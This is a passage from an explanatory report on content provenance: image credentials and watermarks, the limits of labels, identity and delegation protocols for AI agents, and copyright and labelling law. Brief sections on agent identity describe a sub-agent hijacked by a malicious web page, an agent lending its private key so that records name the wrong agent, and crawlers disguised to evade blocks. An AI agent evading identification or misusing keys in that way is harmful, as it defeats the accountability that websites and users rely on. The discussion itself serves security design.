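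One of C2PA's main drafters told Kaye and Dixon that most such tests exposed faults in particular products, possibly built on older versions, and that people should judge the specification separately. A company can fix a faulty product without changing the standard, but this distinction is less reassuring to someone looking at a signed forgery. Golaszewski and colleagues also found weaknesses in the specification itself.

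### Generators that never mark

The simplest way to avoid a mark is to use a generator that doesn't add one. In early 2025, before the EU's marking duties applied, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38 percent (*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content*, 2025). Several large generators have since added credentials. The 38 percent is a share of generators, not of pictures, so the share of AI pictures with a mark may have been higher if the most popular generators were the ones that added marks.

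Companies have reasons both for and against marking the pictures their AI models generate. Many customers want pictures with no sign of AI, and a company that adds marks may lose them to one that doesn't. But models get worse when companies train them on AI-generated material, so it helps a developer to recognise its own output. Rijsbosch and colleagues also suggest that companies running both a generator and a social network may want marks so that they can limit the spread of harmful pictures.

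Neither reason is very strong for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which develop such models, have added invisible watermarking to some of them. The watermarking is often a separate step that runs after the model has made the picture, so a user who controls the software can leave it out. Meta and others have worked on building the watermark into the generation process, which should make it harder to omit. But someone who wants to deceive people could keep using an older model without a watermark, because developers can't recall downloaded copies.

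Stronger watermarks do little against someone willing to use a different generator, but they are more useful against people who use whatever app is already on their phone.

### How much a missing mark reveals

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures, 400 are AI-made. Generators mark 90 percent of those 400, and half of the marks survive until somebody sees the picture. None of the other 600 has an AI mark.

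| | Mark still present | No mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 180 | 220 | 400 |
| Not AI-made | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

A viewer who sees no mark is looking at one of 820 pictures, 220 of which are AI-made:

220 ÷ 820 ≈ 27%

The missing mark lowers the chance that AI made the picture from 40 percent to 27 percent, which is hardly enough to rely on. If every mark survived, only 40 of 640 unmarked pictures, or about 6 percent, would be AI-made. If generators marked only 38 percent of AI pictures and half of those marks survived, about 35 percent of unmarked pictures would be AI-made.

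These are averages over everyone who makes AI pictures, most of whom aren't trying to fool anybody. Suppose ten of the 400 come from people who set out to deceive and chose a generator that never marks its pictures. Before anyone checks for marks, there are ten of these pictures for every 600 that aren't AI-made. The check doesn't change that ratio, because neither kind has a mark. A missing mark therefore doesn't help a viewer tell this sort of deception from a real photograph.

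When more metadata survives, fewer honest AI pictures end up in the unmarked group, but all ten deceptive ones stay in it. The group becomes more trustworthy on average, so a viewer who learns from experience that unmarked pictures are usually real will be less prepared for those ten.

### The case for honest sources

Defenders of provenance can reply that this calculation is the wrong test. According to a PetaPixel article that Kaye and Dixon quote, the original idea was to let publications certify that nobody had altered a picture after its capture, not to fight AI. On this view, a credential helps an honest source show that its picture is unaltered, and nobody should expect a dishonest source to attach one.

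The reply is a good one where people know which pictures ought to have credentials. Suppose a newspaper receives pictures that claim to come from a particular news agency, and one in ten is a fake without a credential. If 95 percent of the agency's real pictures arrive with theirs, a picture without one has about a 69 percent chance of being fake:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69

If only half of the real credentials survive delivery, the chance falls to about 18 percent. So an agency that signs every picture and uses a channel that keeps credentials gives its customers a useful test, even though forgers never cooperate. Losing metadata during delivery mainly hurts honest sources, because it makes their pictures look more like the fakes.

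Microsoft, which helped found C2PA and has an interest in its success, defends a fairly limited version of this claim. It thinks people can verify a picture's origin with high confidence if the manifest was signed in a high-security environment, and can verify more pictures if a linked watermark lets them recover a lost manifest. It excludes conventional offline cameras unless their makers build a protected area into the hardware. Microsoft also warns that a visible watermark without a signed record could mislead people if someone forges it, and could discourage them from checking better evidence.

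Defenders also argue that marks make casual deception harder. Of the 1,000 pictures in the earlier example, 40 might be deceptive, ten from people who chose an unmarked generator and 30 from people who used a popular app without thinking about marks. If half of the app's marks survive, labels expose 15 of the 40, and if all of them survive, labels expose 30. That would be a real gain, especially against hoaxes that people make on impulse.

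Some of those 30 people would probably switch generators once labels began to expose them. Smith adapted in a similar way when he realised that too many plays of one song would attract attention. He told his partners that "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". But he was unusually persistent and had a million dollars a year at stake. A teenager making a fake picture of a teacher may not bother to switch, and deterring people like that is roughly what defenders mean by raising the cost.

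### How viewers read labels

Both arguments depend on viewers drawing sensible conclusions from labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this with 1,354 people from the EU and the United States. Each participant judged the claims in 24 simulated social media posts, half with AI-generated pictures and half with human-made ones. Half of the claims with each kind of picture were true. One group saw no labels, one saw correct AI labels, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

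Labels helped a little with the posts they were meant for, which were false claims with AI pictures. Participants rejected these claims 84.9 percent of the time when the picture carried a label and 82.1 percent when it didn't. But the two groups that saw labels were also more likely to disbelieve true claims with AI pictures and to believe false claims with human-made ones. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it described only how the picture was made.

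Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a scale where zero means guessing, the average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference was very small and only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels do harm, but better evidence that they don't make people more careful in general. Participants also knew they were supposed to find false claims, whereas people scrolling through a feed usually aren't trying to.

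Earlier research found a similar side effect of fact-checking warnings. When only some posts carry a warning, people trust the others more, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this "implied truth effect" persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. Fact-checking warnings differ from AI labels, but participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study made the same kind of mistake when they trusted false claims beside unlabelled photographs. That mistake would also benefit someone using an unmarked picture to deceive.

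Labels can also reduce honest people's credibility. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment in which a representative sample of British adults judged a text less accurate when it carried an AI label. The label had few wider effects, and some other experiments have found no loss of credibility. Where the loss does occur, someone who illustrates a true story with an AI image has a reason to hide the use of AI.

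A warning on every picture without a credential would counter the false reassurance, but it would also hurt honest photographers. Kaye and Dixon cite a researcher who used C2PA on an election observation mission and feared that warnings of "unknown" origin would confuse people and cause distrust. The warnings appeared because the certificates weren't on an approved list. Kaye and Dixon also found a camera maker that planned to offer credentials on certain models only to selected media outlets, under a separate upgrade licence. A freelance photographer with the same camera would have had no credential, and a viewer could not have told her picture from one by someone trying to hide its origin.

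## Do identifiers for AI agents face the same problems?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks such as shopping or research. A website can require an agent to prove its identity and turn it away if the proof fails, whereas a picture editor who receives a photograph without a credential can't get one from the file. Agent identifiers are therefore more likely to work than file metadata where websites require them. But they share the main weakness of music's identifiers, because different companies hold different parts of the record and somebody has to connect them.

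### Four things an identifier can name

Suppose Ruth asks an agent to buy her a microphone. The agent could show the shop an identifier for the model it runs on, for the instance working for Ruth, for the company that operates it, or for Ruth herself.

The model is probably the easiest part of an agent to name, but *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls a hash of a model's weights only a "partial identifier", because every agent built from the same release shares it. An ISWC is limited in the same way, because it covers every recording of a song.

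| In music | For agents | What this identifier leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Musical work | Model | Which of its many instances acted |
| Recording | Running instance | Who asked for the action |
| Label or distributor | Operating company | Which customer gave the instruction |
| Song's owner | Person or firm the agent acts for | Whether an agent acted, and which one |

The comparison is loose because royalties always go to the song's owner, while responsibility for an agent's mistake depends on what went wrong. If the agent orders 50 microphones, the shop needs the link from the instance to Ruth. If thousands of agents make the same mistake on the same day, an investigator needs the link from the instances to their model. In both cases, a valid identifier for one layer is of little use unless it is linked to another layer.

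### Identifiers for running agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system its own identifier. An instance is roughly one chat session, with its user and its history. Two instances of the same model can behave differently because their users gave different instructions, or because an attacker hijacked one of them. The identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. An ID combines this identifier with other information, such as safety documents, past incidents and links to any agents that created the instance or that it created.

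Those links matter when an agent divides up its work. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and it creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make the calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the scammer could choose companies that don't issue IDs. A user can also copy a conversation into a new session by hand, which produces a second, unconnected identifier. Tom similarly gave "Tin Weather" a second identifier when he changed distributor.

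An attacker could alter an ID in transit, invent one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and signatures deal with the first two. To prevent the third, the company running the agent has to bind the ID to what the agent sends.

In a follow-up paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) separate an agent's ID from the evidence behind it. They use "identity binding" for the link to a legally responsible person or company, and "certification" for checked claims about how the agent behaves. An agent ID can carry both. They cite Michael Smith's fake listeners as a reason for platforms to require identity binding. They also note that existing website access tokens each work for only one service, so a token can't link an agent's activity across services or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

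Certification also has a poor precedent. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks, and a study cited in the 2025 paper found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

### How Ruth gives an agent permission

Knowing that an agent works for Ruth doesn't tell a shop what she has allowed it to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding this to OAuth and OpenID Connect, the systems that already let people log in to one service through another or give a calendar app access to their travel bookings. Their design has three tokens:

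- An ID token describes Ruth. Her login provider signs it, as it does for ordinary logins.
- An agent-ID token describes the agent and can include its limitations.
- A delegation token states what the agent may do for Ruth and when the permission expires. Ruth signs it.

The delegation token contains a reference, such as a hash, to each of the others, so nobody can pair Ruth's permission with a different agent. It can also include an address where a shop can check whether she has withdrawn the permission.

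Writing the permission is harder than signing it. Ruth would naturally say "don't spend too much", which software can't enforce. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate her instructions into precise rules, which she then reviews. Ordinary software would enforce the rules, so they would still limit an attacker who tricked the agent. The researchers warn that people who see frequent prompts tend to grant permission without looking properly, and Ruth may do the same if she has to approve rules too often.

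### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth, a method for signing an automated program's requests to websites, solves a narrower problem. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on it. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that the group adopted a draft standard on 1 September 2026.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft by Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, describes a way for websites to identify agents. An agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent then adds three lines to each request: a signature, what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the keys. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature and can use the address as the agent's name from then on. The operator can replace its keys without losing that name, and the website doesn't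 need an earlier agreement with the operator.

A valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The draft explicitly leaves out delegation. A platform that hosts agents for the public may also sign for its customers. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents" that generally take directions from an end user, but the platform signs their requests, so the signature identifies the platform, not the user.

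The draft also has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its published list, but websites keep copies of the list. In the draft's example, they store the list for one day, so a website could accept the stolen key for up to a day after the operator removes it. That is much better than the months for which Adobe's checker accepted a revoked Nikon certificate, but a thief using automated software could still use the key many times in a day.

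Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse it, even without the key. The simplest permitted signature covers the website's name but not the page, so it works anywhere on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and they let agents sign more of the request to limit how a signature can be reused.

### One purchase and two agents

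Payment companies have gone further because they need to know whether the customer agreed to pay. Google's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, uses signed permissions called mandates. An "open" mandate sets limits, and a "closed" one approves a specific purchase.

Suppose Ruth wants the microphone by Friday for no more than $200, and she goes to bed while her agent shops. The agent passes the job to a second agent, run by another company, that specialises in used audio equipment.

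| Step | Who signs | How the link to Ruth can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth approves limits on the purchase and the payment | Ruth, or an agent company that the shop trusts | The company signs without her informed consent |
| Her agent passes the job on | Nobody, under AP2 | No record of the handover exists |
| A shop offers a microphone for $180 | The shop | The shop knows only the second agent's operator |
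| An agent accepts the offer | The agent whose key is in Ruth's mandates | The second agent borrows that key |
| The shop and the payment processor confirm the sale | The shop and the processor | Nobody keeps the receipts, or nobody can find them |

AP2 carefully handles the steps that involve a single agent. Ruth approves the limits on a screen that must run on ordinary software, not a language model. Her open mandates include her agent's public key, so another agent's signature won't match them. The closed mandates contain a hash of the shop's signed offer, which prevents anyone from substituting a different item or price. Her payment provider checks the payment mandate before releasing the means to pay, and the shop checks the purchase against her limits.

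The weak point is the handover between agents. AP2's designers say that one shopping agent could in principle delegate a mandate to another, but the current specification doesn't cover this. Ruth's agent then has three ways to proceed.

Ruth's agent can use the second agent only to search, then sign the purchase itself. The payment record will be complete but won't mention the second agent. If a malicious web page tricked the second agent into recommending a dishonest shop, Ruth's records would show only that her own agent bought from the shop within her limits.

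The first agent can also lend the second agent its private key. Every check will then succeed, but all the records will name the wrong agent. This resembles a recording matched to the wrong song, because in both cases nothing looks missing.

The best option is for Ruth's agent to sign a further, narrower permission that names the second agent's key, one shop and a maximum of $180. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the login standard, would require the recipient to check the whole chain back to Ruth and reject any step that grants more than the one before. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cryptography can stop a later agent from widening the permission, but some systems rely on a model to choose its initial scope. If the model grants too much at the first step, the chain would pass the check even though its permissions are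 excessive.

The shop's software also has to be able to read the chain. If it reads only AP2 mandates, the extra signature is as useless to the shop as a C2PA manifest was to Instagram. The second agent may exist for only a few minutes. *AIP* (2026), another proposal, identifies such temporary agents by their public keys alone, so they don't need a registry. But a key alone doesn't name anyone, so losing the signed permission would also remove the agent's connection to Ruth.

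Complete records can settle some disputes. If the shop sends the wrong microphone, Ruth can show the offer it signed. AP2 leaves others to decide how long anyone must keep these records and how she would retrieve them.

### What changes when a website can refuse

When Tom left the songwriter field blank, his recording went on sale anyway and Ruth bore the loss. If a shop requires mandates and an agent has none, the sale stops. The people who could supply the missing proof find out immediately and have a reason to do so. The rule Lyons and colleagues proposed for ISRCs would have worked in much the same way.

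Under Web Bot Auth, a website can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. It can include a new random number for the agent to sign, so that an old signature won't work. The agent then tries again or leaves. Someone who opens a file usually can't request a missing signature this way, because the camera or generator that made the file is no longer involved.

Chowdhury built a system that uses this moment to check more than the operator's name. A website publishes its terms for each kind of visitor, and an agent signs a statement of its purpose and presents any permission from its user. The checks added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds per request on a single processor, so processing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But this was one researcher's prototype, and websites would still have to agree on the terms and install the software.

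The statement of purpose can also be false. A company can sign a promise to use an article only for answering a question and then train a model on it. The signature makes it easier to hold the company accountable later, but by then the website has already handed over the article.

### Where the protection ends

Refusal works well at a checkout, where the shop can require proof from every agent. It works much less well on a news site, because human readers don't sign their requests. Meunier and Major state that a site can't tell from an unsigned request whether a human or a machine sent it. A site that refused every unsigned request would lose its human readers. If it accepts unsigned requests, an agent that looks like an ordinary browser can get in too.

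An agent can also use Ruth's browser while she is logged in. The shop then knows whose account it is but not that an agent is using it. If a hosting platform signs the agent's request instead, the shop knows which platform sent the agent but not whom the agent works for. The shop needs both kinds of record to know that an agent acted for Ruth. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that even an agent's own credentials don't prove that an agent is present, because an ordinary script can use them too.

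The protection also ends with the session. When an agent signs in to a website and posts a product review or a piece of code, the website can check the signature. Somebody who reads a copy two years later can't, unless the website kept the evidence and attached it to the text. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that develops identity standards, says that permission for an online purchase matters only at the time, while creative work needs "archival-quality identity" for decades. In its example, a music producer's agent hands harmonies to one agent and mastering to another, and a later dispute could depend on who delegated what.

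Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest putting agent IDs in the metadata and watermarks of an agent's output, but they doubt how well these would withstand deliberate attempts to remove them. The output then has all the same problems as Tom's cover picture.

### How many agents identify themselves?

Few did in the best survey so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), published in February, examined public information about 30 prominent agents:

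- 21 had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were AI.
- Seven published stable names and internet addresses that websites could use to verify them.
- Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.
- One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

An agent may disclose more than its documentation mentions, so the first figure could overstate the problem. The Index also counts products rather than traffic, and the one agent that signs its requests may send much more traffic than most of the others. More agents may have started signing since the Index was compiled. DataDome's *AI agent identity crisis* reports that 80 percent of agents rely on a name in the request, which anyone can copy, instead of a method that websites can verify. DataDome sells protection against bots, but its figure is close to the Index's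 finding that 23 of 30 agents lacked stable published details.

Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* found that websites are "not very" ready for agents either, based on a scan that started from the 200,000 most visited domains. Of the sites scanned, 78 percent had a robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated visitors are asked to avoid but can't verify those visitors' names or block them. None of these surveys measures what share of agents' requests carries a valid signature, which would be the closest equivalent to a match rate.

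Some operators have reasons to avoid being identified. In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler. Perplexity has argued that assistants fetching pages for users "work just like a human assistant" and so needn't follow robots.txt. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself as an agent.

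Websites have reasons to block these visitors too. Chowdhury cites Cloudflare's figures for July 2026, when Anthropic's crawlers fetched just under 2,000 pages for every visitor the company sent back, compared with about five for Google. (Visits from apps often go uncounted, and Cloudflare sells tools for charging crawlers.) A site that blocks agents will turn away one that identifies itself but may let in one disguised as Chrome. Musicians who disclose their use of AI face the same problem when a distributor rejects AI music. Signing will probably spread fastest where it helps an agent do something, such as complete a purchase, and slowest where it mainly helps a website keep agents out.

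### Privacy and the power to exclude

If Ruth's agent showed the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records about her, much as advertisers do with cookies. If the agent worked for her for years, its history could reveal her health worries or her politics. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role, not an individual. Chowdhury's design gives each website a different pseudonym for the same person, so a website can recognise a returning subscriber without learning who she is or matching its records with those of other websites.

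Pseudonyms move the problem to the login provider that issues them, which knows who everyone is. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that reveals an identity only when necessary, as internet providers sometimes do in criminal investigations. This seems reasonable for large payments but is hard to justify for reading a news article. In their 2024 paper, they likewise recommended limited trials, mainly where agents spend money or contact people, and said agents without IDs should keep some access.

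That last recommendation would also protect people who run their own agents. If websites required IDs that only large AI companies could issue, a hobbyist would have to use one of those companies or stay off those sites. Web Bot Auth is fairly open, because anyone who can publish a key on a secure website can sign requests. But websites still decide which signatures to trust, and they may ignore a small developer's valid signature.

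A few companies could make that decision for everyone. More than 20 percent of the web uses Cloudflare, according to Chowdhury. Cloudflare planned to start blocking AI agents and training crawlers by default on 15 September 2026, on pages with advertising on newly added sites. Many owners will probably never change the setting. In payments, shops using Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol check agents' signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa has good reasons to vet agents that spend its cardholders' money, but an agent it rejects has no obvious way to buy from a shop that accepts only agents on Visa's list.

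### Competing schemes

Many standards for agent identity have been proposed. Two separate proposals share the name Agent Identity Protocol, one in the *AIP* paper and the other in a draft by Fane (2026), *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*. Ayoub (2026) proposes another scheme in *AgIS Agent Identity* and states that no IETF working group has adopted it. For payments, *Provable Authority* (2026) lists Google's AP2, Visa's protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, and also proposes a new protocol.

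The schemes are less divided than this list suggests. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* says Visa and Mastercard both built on Web Bot Auth, so a shop could use much of the same software to check either company's signatures. Google has also contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for standards that replace passwords. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what a customer approved, to the same group. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, warns that without a common standard, payment systems will describe consent and its limits in incompatible ways.

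Companies are starting to agree on how to sign a request, but they have made less progress on how to pass a permission from one agent to another. In music, the links between codes similarly lagged behind the codes themselves.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may help. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a possible project in February, and NIST took comments until 2 April (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*). It received more than 600 formal responses. The programme for a conference talk on 10 November still described the demonstration project as "planned" (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The project's most useful test would be a purchase like Ruth's, with two agents from different companies and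 a shop that has to trace the permission back to her.

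## Can law make provenance records survive?

A signature stripped from a file can't be recreated from the file itself, so legislators have tried to prevent the loss. They first banned people from removing certain information, and more recently have ordered companies to add, keep or display it. The oldest of these rules, section 1202 of US copyright law, dates from 1998 and has done little to stop platforms from deleting metadata. Newer rules in the EU, California, China and India avoid its main weakness, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

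### What section 1202 forbids

Section 1202 protects "copyright management information", which the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines to include a work's title, the names of its author and owner, the terms for using it, and identifying numbers that refer to any of these. A photographer's name in a picture's metadata counts, and an ISRC in a music file probably would too.

Removing this information isn't enough to break the law. The person suing must also prove two things about the defendant's state of mind:

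- The defendant removed the information intentionally, or distributed copies knowing that someone had removed it without permission.
- The defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement.

A platform that deliberately deletes metadata to save storage space might meet the first condition but not the second.

A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, and up to three times as much for a repeat offence within three years. A company that unlawfully stripped the metadata from a million photographs could in principle owe at least $2.5 billion.

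Section 1202 would not have helped Ruth, because nobody removed her name; Tom had left the songwriter field blank. It probably wouldn't protect the AI label on Tom's cover picture either. "Made by AI" isn't on the list of protected information, and US copyright generally doesn't cover a picture that AI generated from a prompt alone, so deleting the label would rarely conceal an infringement.

### The photographs that lost their metadata

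The leading case on the second condition involved ordinary image processing. Two photographers licensed pictures of houses to estate agents, who uploaded them to property databases using software from CoreLogic. The software saved a smaller copy of each picture and deleted the original. It used ready-made code that could neither read nor write EXIF data, the information that cameras store in a photograph, so the copies lacked it.

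The photographers argued that losing the metadata deprived them of a way to identify infringing copies. Berzon (2018) rejected this argument in *Stevens v. CoreLogic, Inc*, writing for the federal appeals court that covers the western states. The argument would apply whenever anyone removed metadata, so the second condition would have no effect. The photographers needed evidence that infringement was likely to follow, but not that it was certain or had already happened.

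The photographers had no such evidence. Neither had ever used metadata to catch an infringer. One had twice learned that somebody was using his pictures without permission, both times from an estate agent. The court added that anyone who wanted to use a photograph undetected could delete the metadata themselves.

This reasoning makes it hard to sue over deleted metadata unless the metadata is already useful. Photographers have little reason to check metadata that platforms delete, and a platform can then cite their lack of interest as evidence that deleting it does no harm.

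The photographers lost, but their lawsuit still led CoreLogic to improve its software. Within a few months of the first complaint, the company had changed its code to copy EXIF data into the resized pictures, although installing the new version everywhere took longer. The photographers said the new version still dropped the separate IPTC fields, where they could put their names and copyright terms. The fix was evidently feasible, and some other image-processing software already preserved EXIF data.

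### Why platforms went on stripping

Section 1202 had been law for 17 years when researchers tested 15 social media sites in 2015. Berzon noted that seven of them, including Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, did not preserve EXIF data. A decade later, all eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed a content credential. The threat of large damages had not made preservation routine, though the two tests don't show a trend because they covered different sites and kinds of metadata.

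The threat was remote for a platform that only resized pictures. CDAS's *Curb Appeal*, a law firm's analysis of the CoreLogic decision, notes that defendants already used the state-of-mind conditions to defeat these claims, and that the ruling strengthened this defence. Platforms may also have another defence, because Section 1202 applies only to removal without the owner's authority. The court left open whether the photographers had implicitly licensed the removal, and a platform could argue that users agreed to the processing in its terms of service.

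Negotiators deliberately added the condition about infringement. A 1996 draft of the international treaty behind section 1202 would have outlawed knowingly removing the information without authority, whatever the consequences, but delegates asked for a link to infringement. The head of the US Copyright Office later assured Congress that the rule would not apply to people who acted innocently. The condition protected people who changed a file for harmless reasons, but it also left most accidental loss outside the law.

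### Can an AI model remove a credit?

Plaintiffs have recently used section 1202 to sue companies over AI models that learn from credited work and then produce text or code without the credit. In September 2026 the appeals court that had decided CoreLogic ruled against programmers who sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. The programmers alleged that Copilot, an AI coding tool, sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without their names or licence terms.

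In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) held that the programmers could sue because they faced a substantial risk of injury, but that they had not described a violation. In the court's view, Copilot created new works that had never contained credits, rather than removing credits from an existing copy. On this reasoning, an AI model that printed Ruth's lyrics without her name would not have removed her name from anything.

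A platform that resizes a photograph also writes a new file, so it might make the same argument. The argument seems weaker there because the result is plainly a copy of an existing picture, but neither case decided this question.

The court also declined to consider whether companies break the law by removing credits from training material, because the programmers forfeited that argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) called the case an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

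On 4 December 2026 a federal appeals court in New York revived a lawsuit against OpenAI by two news publishers, Raw Story and AlterNet (Patton, 2026, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). The publishers allege that OpenAI removed authors' names, titles and other details from their articles before training ChatGPT on them.

The judges ruled 2–1 that the publishers had plausibly alleged a real injury (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). The majority relied on the allegation that OpenAI made unauthorised copies while removing the details. It did not decide whether losing the details is itself an injury, which is the question that matters most for provenance. The dissenting judge thought the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left the details in place.

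Trial judges have disagreed about similar claims. Sterne Kessler's *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets* (2025) contrasts the original dismissal of Raw Story's case with a ruling that let another news publisher, The Intercept, proceed. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) describes a decision that also let a removal claim go forward. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed an artist's removal claim but allowed the artist to try again. These rulings all came early in the litigation, so none establishes that an AI company broke the law.

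Bersh (2026) argues in *Beyond Infringement* that section 1202 is too broad for AI because training necessarily separates credits from the works they describe. A company could therefore owe enormous damages even if a court found that copying the works was fair use. She thinks courts have applied the intent requirement too weakly to prevent this, which seems at odds with CDAS's view that the CoreLogic case strengthened the defence. Timing may partly explain the difference, since CoreLogic won after the photographers failed to produce evidence, while most of the AI cases are still about what the plaintiffs allege.

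Bersh proposed limiting liability to outputs that exactly match training data. The GitHub ruling six months later appears to protect AI companies further, because the court found no removal even in nearly verbatim copies.

### What the newer rules require

The newer rules don't depend on copyright infringement. They differ mainly in which company has to act.

| Rules and starting date | Who must mark | Who must preserve marks | Who must display a label | Penalty |
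|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50: 2 August 2026 (2 December for existing systems) | Companies that supply generators | Nobody, under Article 50 | Organisations publishing deepfakes or certain AI-written text | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California AI Transparency Act: 2 August 2026 (platforms from 1 January 2027) | Companies whose generators have over 1 million monthly users | Large platforms | Large platforms | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation |
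| China's labelling measures: 1 September 2025 | AI services | Everyone is forbidden to remove marks maliciously | AI services and platforms | Depends on other laws |
| India's amended IT Rules: 20 February 2026 | Services that offer AI tools | Services must not let users remove marks | Large social platforms, among others | Possible loss of legal protection for users' posts |

Article 50 requires the company that supplies a generator to put a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, images, audio and video. The organisation that uses the generator has to disclose deepfakes. It also has to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless an editor has reviewed the text and taken responsibility for it. Private individuals who use AI for personal purposes do not have to make these disclosures.

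The marking duty began in two stages. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply from August.

Article 50 doesn't require social platforms to keep the mark. A generator can comply fully, and a platform can then delete the credential without breaching the article. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures the largest platforms may need to take against serious risks, but a platform can label a picture without preserving its provenance record.

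The Commission has also overseen a voluntary code of practice on marking. Under its first draft, from December 2025, AI companies would combine signed metadata with a watermark because no single method was reliable enough. Using both would help when platforms lose the metadata, but the code can't bind a platform that hasn't signed it.

California comes closest to banning the routine stripping of provenance data. An October 2025 amendment to its AI Transparency Act delayed the Act's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms with more than two million monthly users. From January 2027, these platforms must not knowingly strip provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, as far as preserving it is technically feasible. They must also look for such data, tell users when it shows that AI made or substantially altered something, and let them inspect it.

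A user or regulator wouldn't need to show that stripping led to infringement, the point on which the CoreLogic photographers lost. A platform could still argue about what it knew and what was feasible. The duty to look for marks may also cover cases like LinkedIn's apparent failure to read the AI label in Meta's pictures, if courts decide that IPTC's metadata field is a widely adopted standard. Camera makers have until 2028 to offer provenance data on new devices.

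China's measures require platforms to label files according to the evidence that AI made them. Platforms label a file as AI-generated if its metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says so, and as suspected AI-generated if they find only traces of AI. These labels are more informative than a single label, though viewers may not notice the difference. AI services can supply files without visible labels to users who accept responsibility for labelling them, but the services must keep records of those users for at least six months.

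In India, large social platforms have to ask users whether a post is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. A platform that knowingly ignores the rules risks losing its usual protection from liability for what users post. South Korea and Vietnam also have labelling rules in force or on the way, according to Indicator.

A large maximum penalty doesn't necessarily make a rule effective. If California treats a platform's failure as one violation a day, a year of noncompliance would cost about $1.8 million ($5,000 × 365), which a company the size of Meta could easily afford. Penalties under Section 1202 could be much larger, but the law has seldom mattered for routine metadata stripping because violations are so hard to prove.

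### What the music reform had that these rules lack

The Music Modernization Act created The MLC with guaranteed funding, required streaming services to report what people played, and opened the resulting data to songwriters. The provenance rules have at most a partial counterpart to each of these measures.

None of the four sets of rules funds an organisation to maintain provenance records. The EU and China have regulators, and California's attorney general can sue, but fining a company for failing to mark a picture is very different from spending years finding the picture's missing record. The music reform would have achieved far less if Congress had only fined streaming services for unmatched songs.

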